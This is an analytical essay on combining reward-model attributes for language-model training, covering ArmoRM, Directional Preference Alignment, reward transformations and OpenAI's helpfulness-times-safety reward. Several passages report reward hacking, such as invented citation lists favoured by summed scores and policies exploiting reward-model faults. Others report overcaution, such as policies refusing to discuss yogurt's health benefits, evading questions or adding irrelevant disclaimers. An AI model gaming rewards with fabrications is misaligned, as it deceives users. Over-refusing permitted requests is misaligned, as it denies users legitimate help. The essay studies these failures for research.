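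### Why simple sums do well, and where they fail

UltraFeedback's plain average is an improper linear model, which is a weighted sum whose weights nobody has optimised. The weights may all be equal, or even random as long as their signs are right. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the classic defence of such models, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that they often predicted outcomes, such as students' later success, better than experts who had the same information. He argued that people are good at knowing which attributes matter and in which direction, but much worse at combining them.

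One of his examples had interactions built in. Experimenters gave ellipses a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were levels of size, eccentricity and greyness. A sum with equal weights correlated with the true values at 0.97. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let each attribute take the levels 1 to 5 independently and with equal chances, and write i = 3 + a, j = 3 + b and k = 3 + c. The value becomes

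27 + 6(a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ca).

The additive part has a variance of 216 and the interactions have a variance of only 12, so the additive part explains 95% of the variation, which again corresponds to a correlation of 0.97. Keeney, too, has remarked that an additive form may approximate preferences well when it isn't exactly right.

UltraFeedback's reward model remained useful under mild optimisation. Cui and colleagues had a model write up to 16 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 76.5% with one response to 91.5% with 16. However, GPT-4 decided the wins and had also supplied the attribute scores. Cui and colleagues then used the same reward model for reinforcement learning, and both people and GPT-4 compared the trained model with its rivals on three benchmarks. Its average win rate was 64.3% according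 to people and 67.3% according to GPT-4. The two differed more on one benchmark, where people gave it 46.3% and GPT-4 gave it 61.0%. On another, people rated it more favourably than GPT-4 did.

Stronger optimisation can defeat a sum that has made no mistakes on ordinary responses. Suppose a user values the product of truthfulness t and instruction following f, each scored from 1 to 5. Then

t × f = ((t + f)² − (t − f)²) / 4.

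If the two scores never differ by more than one point in ordinary responses, a higher sum always means a higher product, so the sum ranks every pair correctly. A user might then ask for ten scientific papers on an obscure subject that the model knows little about. The scores in this example are invented.

| Response | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Sum | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
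| Three papers, some details wrong | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Five papers, some details wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Ten invented papers, perfectly formatted | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose one response in a hundred contains an invented list and the others total at most 5. The problem would barely show in a random sample of responses. Best-of-n selection keeps an invented list whenever one appears, which happens 15% of the time with 16 responses and 92% with 256. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If the other responses all total 5 and β is 0.2, the best policy under the training formula writes an invented list 60% of the time.

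The sum fails here because the model can't produce a response that is good on both attributes. For an easy request, the sum and the product would both pick an answer that scores 5 on each. Dawes's defence is therefore stronger when all the attributes can improve together than when a prompt forces a trade-off. Scoring errors cause similar trouble, because training favours whatever a judge wrongly rewards. JudgeProfile's 82% is an average over pairs of responses from existing models, which were not optimised for the fitted sum. To find out whether a sum still works when responses are optimised for it, developers need people to compare the responses that score highest under it.

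## ArmoRM and Directional Preference Alignment: weights set by the prompt or the user

UltraFeedback's average and the HelpSteer2 sums apply the same weights to every prompt and every user. A fixed weight is hard to defend for length, because the value of length probably depends on what the user asks. Two methods published in 2024 by the same first author let the weights vary. In ArmoRM, a neural network computes them from the prompt, and in Directional Preference Alignment, the user sets them.

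### How ArmoRM turns nineteen scores into one

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on pairwise choices. They kept its parameters fixed and added a regression layer that predicts nineteen ratings of a response, such as helpfulness, honesty and code readability. The ratings come from eight datasets with different scales, so they rescaled each one linearly to run from 0 to 1. No response has all nineteen ratings, and training ignores the missing ones.

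The next step is a correction for verbosity. Most of the predicted scores rise with length, and the team didn't want the total to inherit this. From each score rᵢ they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score v:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢv,

with λᵢ chosen so that rᵢ′ and v have zero rank correlation across the responses in UltraFeedback.

A second small network, the gating network, then receives the frozen model's representation of the prompt x and outputs nineteen weights gᵢ(x). They are never negative and always add up to 1. The final score of response y is

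R(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁′ + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉′.

The team trained the gating network on about a million pairwise choices from ten datasets, using the Bradley–Terry formula, so nobody set the weights by hand. Despite its name, the network can't make one score count only when another meets a condition, because its input doesn't include the response.

### The corrected score is still a weighted sum

Substituting the correction into the total gives

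R(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁ + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉ − (g₁(x)λ₁ + … + g₁₉(x)λ₁₉)v.

Verbosity is one of the nineteen scores. Its corrected version is (1 − λ)v, which is uncorrelated with v only if λ is 1, so the corrected score is zero and drops out. The other eighteen scores keep their weights, and the raw verbosity score gets a weight of minus the sum of their gᵢ(x)λᵢ. The code on the model's Hugging Face page does the same calculation by multiplying the gating network's output by a fixed matrix to get the final coefficient of each raw score.

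Suppose there were only three scores, with λ = 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. If the network gives a prompt weights of 0.6 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and 0.1 on verbosity, the total is

0.6 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety − 0.36 × verbosity.

For a second prompt with the weights on helpfulness and safety swapped, the weight on verbosity becomes −0.27. The length penalty differs between the two prompts only because helpfulness happened to correlate more strongly with verbosity than safety did, not because anyone judged that brevity matters more for the first prompt. As long as the λs are positive, the weight on verbosity can't rise above zero, even when a user asks for a 2,000-word essay, so extra length can earn reward only by raising the other scores.

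### What zero correlation establishes

Zero correlation in a collection of responses doesn't establish preferential independence, which concerns a person's trade-offs. A reader may want detail in correct answers and brevity in wrong ones. The correction subtracts the same amount per point of verbosity from both, so it represents her preferences no better than the uncorrected sum does. It also subtracts any real benefit of longer answers along with any preference the raters had for length itself.

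A correlation of zero in one collection of responses may not hold in another. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) uses ArmoRM's separate scores to study a family of small language models. In the human-rated HelpSteer data, when two responses differed on both attributes, the more helpful one was also the more verbose 77% of the time. But when a fine-tuned Llama 2 model answered HelpSteer prompts, ArmoRM's helpfulness and verbosity scores for those answers had a correlation of −0.16. Subtracting a positive multiple of the verbosity score from the helpfulness score would make that correlation more negative.

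Even on UltraFeedback, the total reward may still correlate with verbosity once its components no longer do. Uncorrelated components would guarantee an uncorrelated total if ArmoRM used Pearson correlation and fixed weights, but it uses rank correlation, and its weights vary with the prompt.

### Dependence on the prompt and dependence between attributes

Within one prompt, the gating network's weights are constants. The score has the form

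u(y | x) = w₁(x)s₁(y) + … + wₙ(x)sₙ(y),

which is compatible with additive utility. Best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter that the trade-offs differ for the next one.

The situation is different if the weight on one attribute would have to change with the response's score on another:

u(y | x) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂(s₁(y))s₂(y).

This is an interaction, and a network that reads only the prompt can't produce it. A developer can find out which kind of dependence she faces by holding the prompt fixed, changing the correctness of the two answers, and asking raters again at what rate they would trade correctness for clarity. If the rate changes, weights set by the prompt will not be enough.

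Reinforcement learning averages rewards over prompts, so varying the weights by prompt also changes which policies earn the highest average reward. Suppose half the prompts are about household chemicals, where safety has a weight of 0.8, and half are about algebra, where it has a weight of 0.1. One policy scores 1 on safety for chemicals and 0.5 for algebra, and another does the reverse. Both average 0.75, so a sum with fixed weights gives them equal credit for safety. With weights set by the prompt, safety contributes 0.425 to the first policy's average reward and 0.25 to the second's, which is surely closer to what a developer wants. The developer then has to monitor scores separately for each type of prompt, since the overall averages no longer determine the reward.

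Wang, Xiong and colleagues motivate the gating network with a similar contrast. They want a large weight on safety for prompts that easily lead to unsafe responses, so that those responses rank below safe ones. When the prompt asks for help with mathematics, they want the weight mainly on helpfulness. As described, the weights depend on the prompt, which additive utility within each prompt can accommodate.

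The mathematics half of the example may not require varying weights. If every answer to an algebra question is perfectly safe, a large fixed weight on safety adds the same amount to each total and doesn't change the ranking. Lowering the weight helps mainly because the predicted safety score is noisy and will differ a little between equally safe answers. The network would then be correcting for prediction errors, as the weights found by search in HelpSteer2 probably did.

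The network sets its weights from the prompt, so it may be unable to penalize detail only in dangerous answers. Suppose a user asks how to clear a wasps' nest out of an attic. More detail improves a safe answer, but it may make an answer that recommends petrol and a match worse, because the reader is more likely to manage it. No set of weights for this prompt would then correctly rank all four answers, a detailed and a brief version of each.

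### Nineteen scores, far fewer attributes

Seven of ArmoRM's datasets supply the nineteen ratings, and the eighth reuses one of UltraFeedback's. Grouping them roughly by what they cover shows how much they overlap:

| What the rating covers | Ratings in ArmoRM |
|---|---|
| The response as a whole | UltraFeedback overall score, Prometheus score, Argilla-Capybara overall quality, Argilla-OpenOrca judge score |
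| Helpfulness | HelpSteer helpfulness, UltraFeedback helpfulness |
| Truth | HelpSteer correctness, UltraFeedback truthfulness, UltraFeedback honesty |
| Following instructions | UltraFeedback instruction following, CodeUltraFeedback instruction following |
| Clarity | HelpSteer coherence, CodeUltraFeedback readability, style and explanation |
| Complexity | HelpSteer complexity (of language), CodeUltraFeedback complexity (of code) |
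| Safety | BeaverTails safe or unsafe |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer verbosity |

A single factual error could lower all the scores in the first three rows, nine of the nineteen. The team noticed the similarities but kept the ratings separate because people in the United States had rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback, using different guidelines. That is a good reason to predict the ratings separately, since merging them would mix two scales, but it doesn't remove the redundancy when they are added together.

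Redundancy matters here because the team wanted a reward model that people could read and adjust. In its example, a developer finds that a high score comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, and changes the rule to count only helpfulness. With ArmoRM's list, she would find credit for truth spread across correctness, truthfulness and four overall scores, so setting one of these weights to zero would leave much of that credit in place.

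ArmoRM's outputs may overlap even more than the human ratings do. On the Llama 2 responses that Tsoi and Dönmez scored, ArmoRM's helpfulness scores correlated at 0.98 with correctness and 0.91 with coherence. In HelpSteer2's human ratings, those correlations were 0.94 and 0.50. Differences between the two sets of responses could explain some of the gap. But all nineteen outputs are computed linearly from a frozen network that learned to predict one overall choice, which is a likely source of a halo effect.

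### RewardBench, and what caused the gain

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, and the frozen model it is built on scored 83.6. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, which is more than forty times as large as ArmoRM, scored 89.3.

| Category | Frozen Bradley–Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat, hard pairs | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |

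ArmoRM differs from the frozen model in its regression on ratings, its verbosity correction, its gating network and a large amount of extra training data. Wang, Xiong and colleagues take the gain over the frozen model as evidence for both the multi-attribute design and the gating, but no published ablation separates the effects of these differences. The extra data includes 80,000 pairs based on step-by-step mathematical solutions, which could explain part of the jump in reasoning. One could isolate the effect of the gating by training a single set of nineteen constant weights on the same million pairs and measuring how much accuracy falls. Without that test, the result is equally consistent with prompt-dependent trade-offs and with better fixed weights.

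*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses software that traces how a reward model forms its score to compare ArmoRM with Skywork, a single-score reward model of the same size. The comparison covers about 695 RewardBench pairs sorted into helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In Skywork, the score gap between the better and the worse response reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network for every kind of pair. In ArmoRM, it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through, with much more variation. The paper also identifies the ten components that contributed most for each kind of pair. The overlap between these lists, where 1 means identical, was 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork and 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM.

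Nadaf attributes both differences to ArmoRM's multi-attribute, gated architecture. That is doubtful, because his measurements use the plain average of the nineteen output directions and leave out the gating network. The layers he traced also belong to the frozen model, which was never trained on separate attribute ratings. Comparing his results with those for that model's own single output would show whether the nineteen ratings made any difference. His contribution figures are also weak evidence about causes, because in ArmoRM they had almost no correlation with the change in score when he swapped a component's activity between the two responses.

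His findings on length are limited in the same way. The average output direction aligned slightly negatively with an internal direction for verbosity (−0.05, compared with 0.32 in Skywork), and a direct test found almost no length bias. But that test used only three pairs of responses, and neither measurement includes the verbosity correction.

### Letting the user choose a direction

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, hand the trade-off to the user. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, describes a user's preference by two numbers whose squares add up to 1:

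R = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity.

The user writes the numbers into the instructions to the language model. For example, v₁ = 0.8 and v₂ = −0.6 should produce helpful but fairly short answers. Helpfulness here is the average of UltraFeedback's four scores, verbosity comes from HelpSteer, and both run from 0 to 100.

To teach a 7-billion-parameter model to follow such instructions, the team drew five directions for each prompt and had the model write sixteen responses for each direction. They kept the response with the highest R and fine-tuned the model on the kept responses, with the direction included in the prompt. They repeated this four times. The length of the vector (v₁, v₂) can be fixed because each round uses only the order of the sixteen totals, which depends on the exchange rate set by the vector's direction.

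The weights (0.8, −0.6) express a user's preference only if she thinks a gain of three points in helpfulness exactly offsets an increase of four points in verbosity, since 0.8 × 3 = 0.6 × 4. This rate must be the same for poor and excellent answers, and for answers of one line and of three pages.

She must also know how widely the responses to her prompt range on each attribute. Suppose they range from 50 to 70 on helpfulness and from 20 to 80 on verbosity. Helpfulness can then change the total by 16 points and verbosity by 36, so a direction that seems to put helpfulness first will mostly select for brevity. A user typing the weights into a chat window doesn't see these ranges.

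Finally, she has to prefer less verbosity however short the answer already is. With the strongest verbosity penalty the team trained on, weights of about 0.71 on helpfulness and −0.71 on verbosity, a full answer scoring 60 for helpfulness and 50 for verbosity gets 7.1, while a near-empty one scoring 20 and 5 gets 10.6. No user can ask for more length, because the team sampled only zero or negative weights on verbosity. They argue that helpfulness and verbosity rise together, so rewarding helpfulness already encourages longer answers. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't help someone who wants more detail than the helpfulness score rewards.

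According to the team's own reward model, the trained policy offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than a standard model trained on pairwise choices. But when GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to a separate set of 805 prompts, the two models were about equal. The team suggests that GPT-4 Turbo has different preferences from the reward model that picked the training responses.

### Users with an ideal length

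A user can't use a direction to ask for an answer of moderate length, because a weighted sum never favours the middle of a scale when the other scores are equal. An older method, SteerLM, lets the user request levels instead, such as 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. The user can then ask for the middle of a scale, but the requested combination of levels may not exist. Wang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that is extremely helpful and only a few words long, and warn that the model behaves unpredictably when asked for one. Directions avoid this problem because some available response always has the highest weighted total.

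Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, combine target levels with a choice among existing responses. A language model scores each response on HelpSteer2's five attributes, and the system picks the one closest to the user's target levels t. Picking the closest response is the same as maximising

−(s₁ − t₁)² − … − (s₅ − t₅)².

This is an additive utility in which each single-attribute function peaks at its target, so it can represent an ideal length without an interaction term.

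The distance rule counts a step in complexity as heavily as a step in correctness. Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work. The rule also penalises a response for exceeding its target, which makes sense for length but makes little sense for correctness.

In practice, poor scoring was the bigger obstacle. Adams and colleagues tested how often the system chose the response closest to the target according to the human ratings. Over a sample of targets, it succeeded 59.0% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter scorer and 68.4% with a 70-billion-parameter one, while guessing between two responses would succeed half the time.

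### Policies that follow stated weights

Later work applies adjustable weights to other pairs of attributes. Tsoi and Dönmez trained a separate version of a language model for each of several weightings of helpfulness against one other attribute. With the HelpSteer data, correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight. Users gain little from adjusting the weights of attributes that overlap so heavily. Training for concision, however, produced a trade-off, since low weights on helpfulness gave shorter answers, high weights gave more helpful ones, and no weight improved both.

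With the UltraFeedback data, the second attribute got worse at every weight, although its scores had correlated with helpfulness at 0.81 to 0.88 before training. Much of this apparent conflict between values such as truthfulness and helpfulness came from repetition in the trained models' answers, which ran up to about 970 words and nearly all contained repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition, ArmoRM's scores for both attributes rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on its scale. A developer who relied on the first scores would have adjusted the weights to fix a measurement problem.

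A single policy can also learn to follow different weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights in the prompt as percentages, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and used reinforcement learning to maximise the corresponding weighted sum. Their method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the policy currently performs worst. When asked what animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model listed some at 100% helpful, added advice about licences at 50% each, and refused at 100% harmless. Training took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models.

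The percentages depend on units just as a direction does, though they look easier to interpret. MAESTRO multiplies them by the raw outputs of two reward models, so "50% each" would set a different trade-off if either model's outputs were twice as large. Putting a heavy weight on one score also exposes that score's faults. On one dataset, policies told to favour harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, because the harmlessness reward model gave refusals high scores.

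### Trade-offs that no weights select

Being able to choose any weights still doesn't let a user reach every reasonable compromise. In this invented example, helpfulness and brevity run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on helpfulness:

| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
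| One word | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Short paragraph | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The paragraph is on the Pareto front, the set of options that one can improve on one attribute only by losing on another, because neither of the other responses is at least as good on both attributes. Yet no value of w gives the paragraph the highest weighted sum. As w rises, the choice jumps at 0.5 from the one-word response to the full explanation. Wang, Lin and colleagues justify their method by saying that different weights cover much of the front, but this is true only where the front has no dents of this kind. Even without dents, evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced trade-offs, as Lee and colleagues note.

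Lee and colleagues also explain that a weighted sum covers the whole front if the available policies include every mixture of responses, because the front of average scores then doesn't curve inward. For example, a policy that gives the full explanation half the time and one word otherwise averages 0.55 on both attributes, which beats the paragraph's 0.5. They call the availability of every mixture an idealisation, since a single trained model may not be able to reproduce them all.

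The mixture also doesn't help a user who reads only one answer. Half the time she gets a lecture and half the time a single word, but never the paragraph she wanted. Someone who values responses by helpfulness times brevity would rate the paragraph at 0.25 and the mixture at 0.10. The mixture is better only for people who care only about the average of each score.

The last column of the table shows that the paragraph can rank first without any interaction term. Taking square roots before adding heavily penalizes a very low score on either attribute, so the paragraph ranks above both other responses and the mixture. In general, for any response on the Pareto front, some additive utility ranks it first. Each single-attribute function only has to rise steeply just below the level that response achieves. An interaction term becomes necessary when the same curves have to rank many different sets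 of responses and no choice of curves ranks them all correctly.

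## Helpfulness and harmlessness as a two-attribute utility

When a user asks for something dangerous, the most helpful answer may also be the most harmful. Anyone combining the two scores must decide how much helpfulness, if any, can make up for a given harm. Decision analysts call this compensation. A weighted sum permits it without limit, because a large enough gain on one attribute offsets any loss on the other. Many people would accept some compensation for minor harms but none for grave ones. Developers have tried to build this preference into training by applying a nonlinear function to the scores before adding them, by multiplying the scores, or by setting a limit on harm.

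### What the two scores measure

Developers usually fit one Bradley–Terry model to comparisons of helpfulness and another to comparisons of harmlessness. Adding the same offset C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x doesn't change the model's predictions, so a harmlessness score of zero has no fixed meaning. A refusal could receive that score on one prompt and a recipe for poison could receive it on another.

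This offset is not a problem in a plain sum, but once a developer sets a threshold or applies a curve, it determines which responses fall on each side of the threshold or the curve's bend.

Score differences are logarithms of odds. If one answer beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time, their scores differ by 2.3. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that, with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by about ten, compared with the starting model. If the reference was already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers.

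### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues start from a goal for training and derive the curve from it. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response with score r_ref(x). By the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of this is

p(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Subtracting the reference score cancels the offset C(x). The trained policy should take the starting model's probability for each response and multiply it by p(x, y) to the power 1/β, so that responses likely to be good become more common. The best policy under the usual training formula multiplies the same starting probability by exp(u(x, y)/β), where u is the reward. The two agree if

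u(x, y) = log p(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Far below the reference, this curve has a slope of nearly one, so each point of score counts almost in full. The slope is one half at the reference, and gains above it soon count for almost nothing. The answers that win 99% and 99.9% of the time now differ by a factor of only 1.01.

For two attributes, the goal is a response that is good on both. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one attribute is independent of the judgement on the other. The chance of passing both is then the product of the two chances, and its logarithm is a sum:

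u = log p_help + log p_harmless.

The assumption concerns raters' verdicts on a single response, and it could fail if strict raters tend to fault a response on both attributes. It doesn't require the two attributes to be uncorrelated across responses, and it is unrelated to preferential independence.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses:

| Response | Chance of beating the reference on each attribute | Combined odds | Sum of raw scores | Chance of being good on both |
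|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.9 and 0.9 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 and 0.99 | 0.82 × 99 = 81 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums tie, so training leaves the relative probability of the two responses unchanged. With the transformed sum and β = 1, training raises the probability of the balanced response relative to the lopsided one by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, about 1.8. The balanced response ranks higher even if the two judgements aren't independent, because its chance of being good on both is at least 0.8, while the lopsided response's chance is at most 0.45. The independence assumption matters more for middling responses. If a response has a 0.5 chance of being good on each, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

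The transformation limits how much one attribute can compensate for the other, but some compensation remains. Under the raw sum, a response with only a 0.1 chance of passing on harmlessness ties with the balanced one if its chance on helpfulness is 0.9986. Under the transformed sum, no response with a harmlessness chance below 0.81 can match the balanced one, however helpful it is. But a dangerous request may have no balanced answer. Suppose a harmful answer has chances of 0.99 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, while a bare refusal has 0.05 and 0.95. The products are 0.099 and 0.048, so the harmful answer ranks first.

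The transformation also does not turn agreement among raters into amounts of value. In the earlier example of a medical answer with a typo and a wrong dose, 95% of raters favour each correction. If the reference is the version with only the typo corrected, correcting the typo raises u by 2.3, and then correcting the dose raises it by 0.6. Wherever the reference lies, u rises more for the lower of two equal steps in reward, even if the upper step matters far more to the patient.

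### Testing the transformed sum

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if a larger, separate reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both attributes. The baseline was the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. The transformed sum won more often than the baseline, both in best-of-n selection with up to 191 responses and in reinforcement learning at every distance from the starting model.

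They attribute the gain under mild optimisation mainly to the requirement that a response be good on both attributes. Under strong optimisation, the raw rewards also led the policy to exploit faults in the reward models. Policies trained on raw helpfulness wrote more lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness more often told users to consult a therapist or a lawyer. The transformed rewards reduced both tendencies.

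The definition of a win favours the method, because Wang and colleagues derived the formula from that same goal. Someone who accepts some harm in exchange for more help could score the same policies differently. The combined reinforcement learning also used only prompts from the helpfulness data, so it provides little evidence about requests where the two attributes conflict sharply.

The transformed sum has no explicit weights, but the references serve the same purpose. If the helpfulness reference is low, most responses soon exceed it and training concentrates on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues used the starting model's median for both attributes in best-of-n selection and raised the helpfulness reference to roughly the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning. In a separate test on helpfulness, the log-sigmoid curve did worse than the raw score when the reference was zero for every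 prompt, which shows how much the reference matters.

### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a utility for consumption that always rises, but by less and less. Its slope is unlimited near zero consumption and fades to nothing at very high consumption. Their transformation of a score r has a threshold τ:

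f(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and f(r) = b(r − τ) if r ≤ τ,

where U(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log c when γ = 1. A larger γ flattens the curve faster above the threshold, and a larger b penalises low scores more.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the curve to harmlessness only and added the raw helpfulness score. They searched over settings and chose b = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. With these settings, a harmlessness score of 3 counts as 1.4, and a score of −3 counts as −6. They used Google's Gemma 2B both as the policy and as the starting point for the two reward models. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model then compared responses from the policy trained with the curve to those from a policy trained on the plain sum of the two scores.

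| Setting | Harmlessness: wins, excluding ties | Harmlessness: ties | Helpfulness: wins, excluding ties | Helpfulness: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty below the threshold (b = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No flattening above it (γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The transformed policy won about 34% of all comparisons on harmlessness and lost 11%. On helpfulness, it won 42% and lost 39%. It therefore became less harmful with little or no loss of helpfulness, though the baseline was weak. The baseline gave the two raw scores equal weight and often appended irrelevant medical disclaimers, even when the question was about hot dog toppings. Comparing the transformed policy with baselines that use several other weights would show how much of the gain came from the transformation's curve and how much from penalising harm more heavily.

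The flattening appears to have contributed little. Without it, the harmlessness curve is two straight lines with different slopes, but the average of the two win rates falls only from 63.5% to 62.5% (last row of the table). Removing the extra penalty had a much larger effect because the policy began to evade questions.

The curve also departs from the Inada conditions where harm is greatest, because its slope below the threshold stays at 2 instead of growing without bound. Two points of helpfulness therefore make up for the loss of one point of harmlessness, whether the response is slightly harmful or appalling. The threshold of zero also has no fixed meaning in a Bradley–Terry score. It may have worked because the reward model's zero fell in a similar place on most prompts, but the comparison data don't guarantee this.

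### Both methods still add

After their transformations, both methods compute

u = f(helpfulness) + g(harmlessness).

This is an additive utility. The curves correct the single-attribute functions, so their success over raw sums is evidence that those functions shouldn't be linear, but not evidence against adding them. Preferring the balanced response to the lopsided one isn't evidence against addition either, since a sum of logarithms already ranks the balanced response first.

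A preference between gambles could be evidence against it. In the invented example below, each policy flips a coin to choose between two kinds of response, which have the listed chances of being good on helpfulness and on harmlessness.

| Policy | Its responses | Average sum of logs | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.9) or (0.1, 0.1) | −2.41 | 0.41 |
| B | (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) | −2.41 | 0.09 |
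| C | always (0.5, 0.5) | −1.39 | 0.25 |

The sum of logs and the product rank single responses identically but rank policies differently. If the judgements are independent, the average product is the share of responses that are good on both attributes. Someone who wants that share to be high prefers A to B by a wide margin. This preference violates additive independence, so no sum can represent it, whatever curves are chosen. The sum of logs also ranks C first because it penalizes a very low chance so heavily.

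Wang and colleagues start from a goal in which the two attributes interact strongly, since a response counts as a success only if it is good on both. They take the logarithm, which turns this goal into a sum, because the best policy under the training formula depends on the exponential of the reward. The logarithm is meant to steer training toward a target distribution, not to describe how people feel about gambles. Neither group asked raters to choose between policies like A and B, so their results can't show whether people's preferences over gambles are additive.

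### When the request is dangerous

OpenAI uses a reward that multiplies. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score helpfulness h and safety s from 0 to 1 and train on

r = h × s.

OpenAI used the product of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s as a reward for GPT-5. The average reward therefore depends on whether helpfulness and safety occur in the same response. If two policies have the same average helpfulness and the same average safety, the reward favours the one whose more helpful responses also tend to be safer. A response with a severe violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. When a violation is borderline, greater helpfulness can still compensate for lower safety. For example, an answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets 0.45, more than the 0.40 that a perfectly safe answer with h = 0.4 gets.

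Under the product, a bare refusal would score zero if it had no helpfulness, the same as detailed instructions for a bomb. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by counting two kinds of helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how far the response does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it supports the user's underlying goals and well-being, for example by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. A response scores high on helpfulness if it does well on either.

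Under Yuan and colleagues' definition, the meaning of helpfulness shifts with the request. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead had raters judge helpfulness without regard to harm. In their example of two answers to "How to become a serial killer", the more complete one counts as more helpful and the refusal as more harmless. This keeps the attributes separate, but it makes extra helpfulness hard to value. Few people would give any credit for a clearer murder plan, even if the clarity made it no more dangerous. For most people, then, the value of helpfulness depends on harmlessness, which is an interaction. Yuan and colleagues' definition removes some of this dependence by changing the attribute, but a score of 0.8 may then describe a finished task on one prompt and a tactful refusal on another.

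The definition of harmlessness has a similar problem. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on Anthropic's data. On average, the models trained only on harmlessness picked the right response in 98.7% of test cases that called for a refusal, but in only 5.8% of cases where the prompt looked dangerous but deserved an answer. Their score therefore comes close to measuring whether a response is a refusal. A canned refusal would then be a poor reference for the log-sigmoid curve on ordinary prompts, because real answers would tend to score below the refusal, where the curve is steepest.

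Tanwar and Atanasova also trained models on both kinds of comparison at once. These mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones, and nearly half of the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other. Their summary measure is the share of cases that a mixed model gets right among those that at least one specialised model got right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. This measure overstates the problem, because if all three models guessed at random between two responses, it would average 0.5 even though the mixed model would be no worse than the specialised ones.

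OpenAI compared its method with refusal training in two otherwise identical models, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method improved safety on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and kept it about the same on malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. This is partly because the scale gives a flat refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. But human reviewers using their own judgement on 2,000 prompts also found the new model's responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

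These results support the training method as a whole, which also included a new safety policy and different example answers. Replacing h × s with a sum of curves and keeping everything else the same would show what the multiplication contributed.

### Safety as a limit

Safe RLHF treats harmlessness as a condition to meet while maximising helpfulness. Raters first label each response safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs on the two attributes separately. Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to train a cost model that scores harm, with positive costs for unsafe responses and negative costs for safe ones. The labels give the Bradley–Terry score a fixed zero, which comparisons alone can't supply. HelpSteer2's raters gave a similar pass-or-fail label, but its reward models never learned to predict it.

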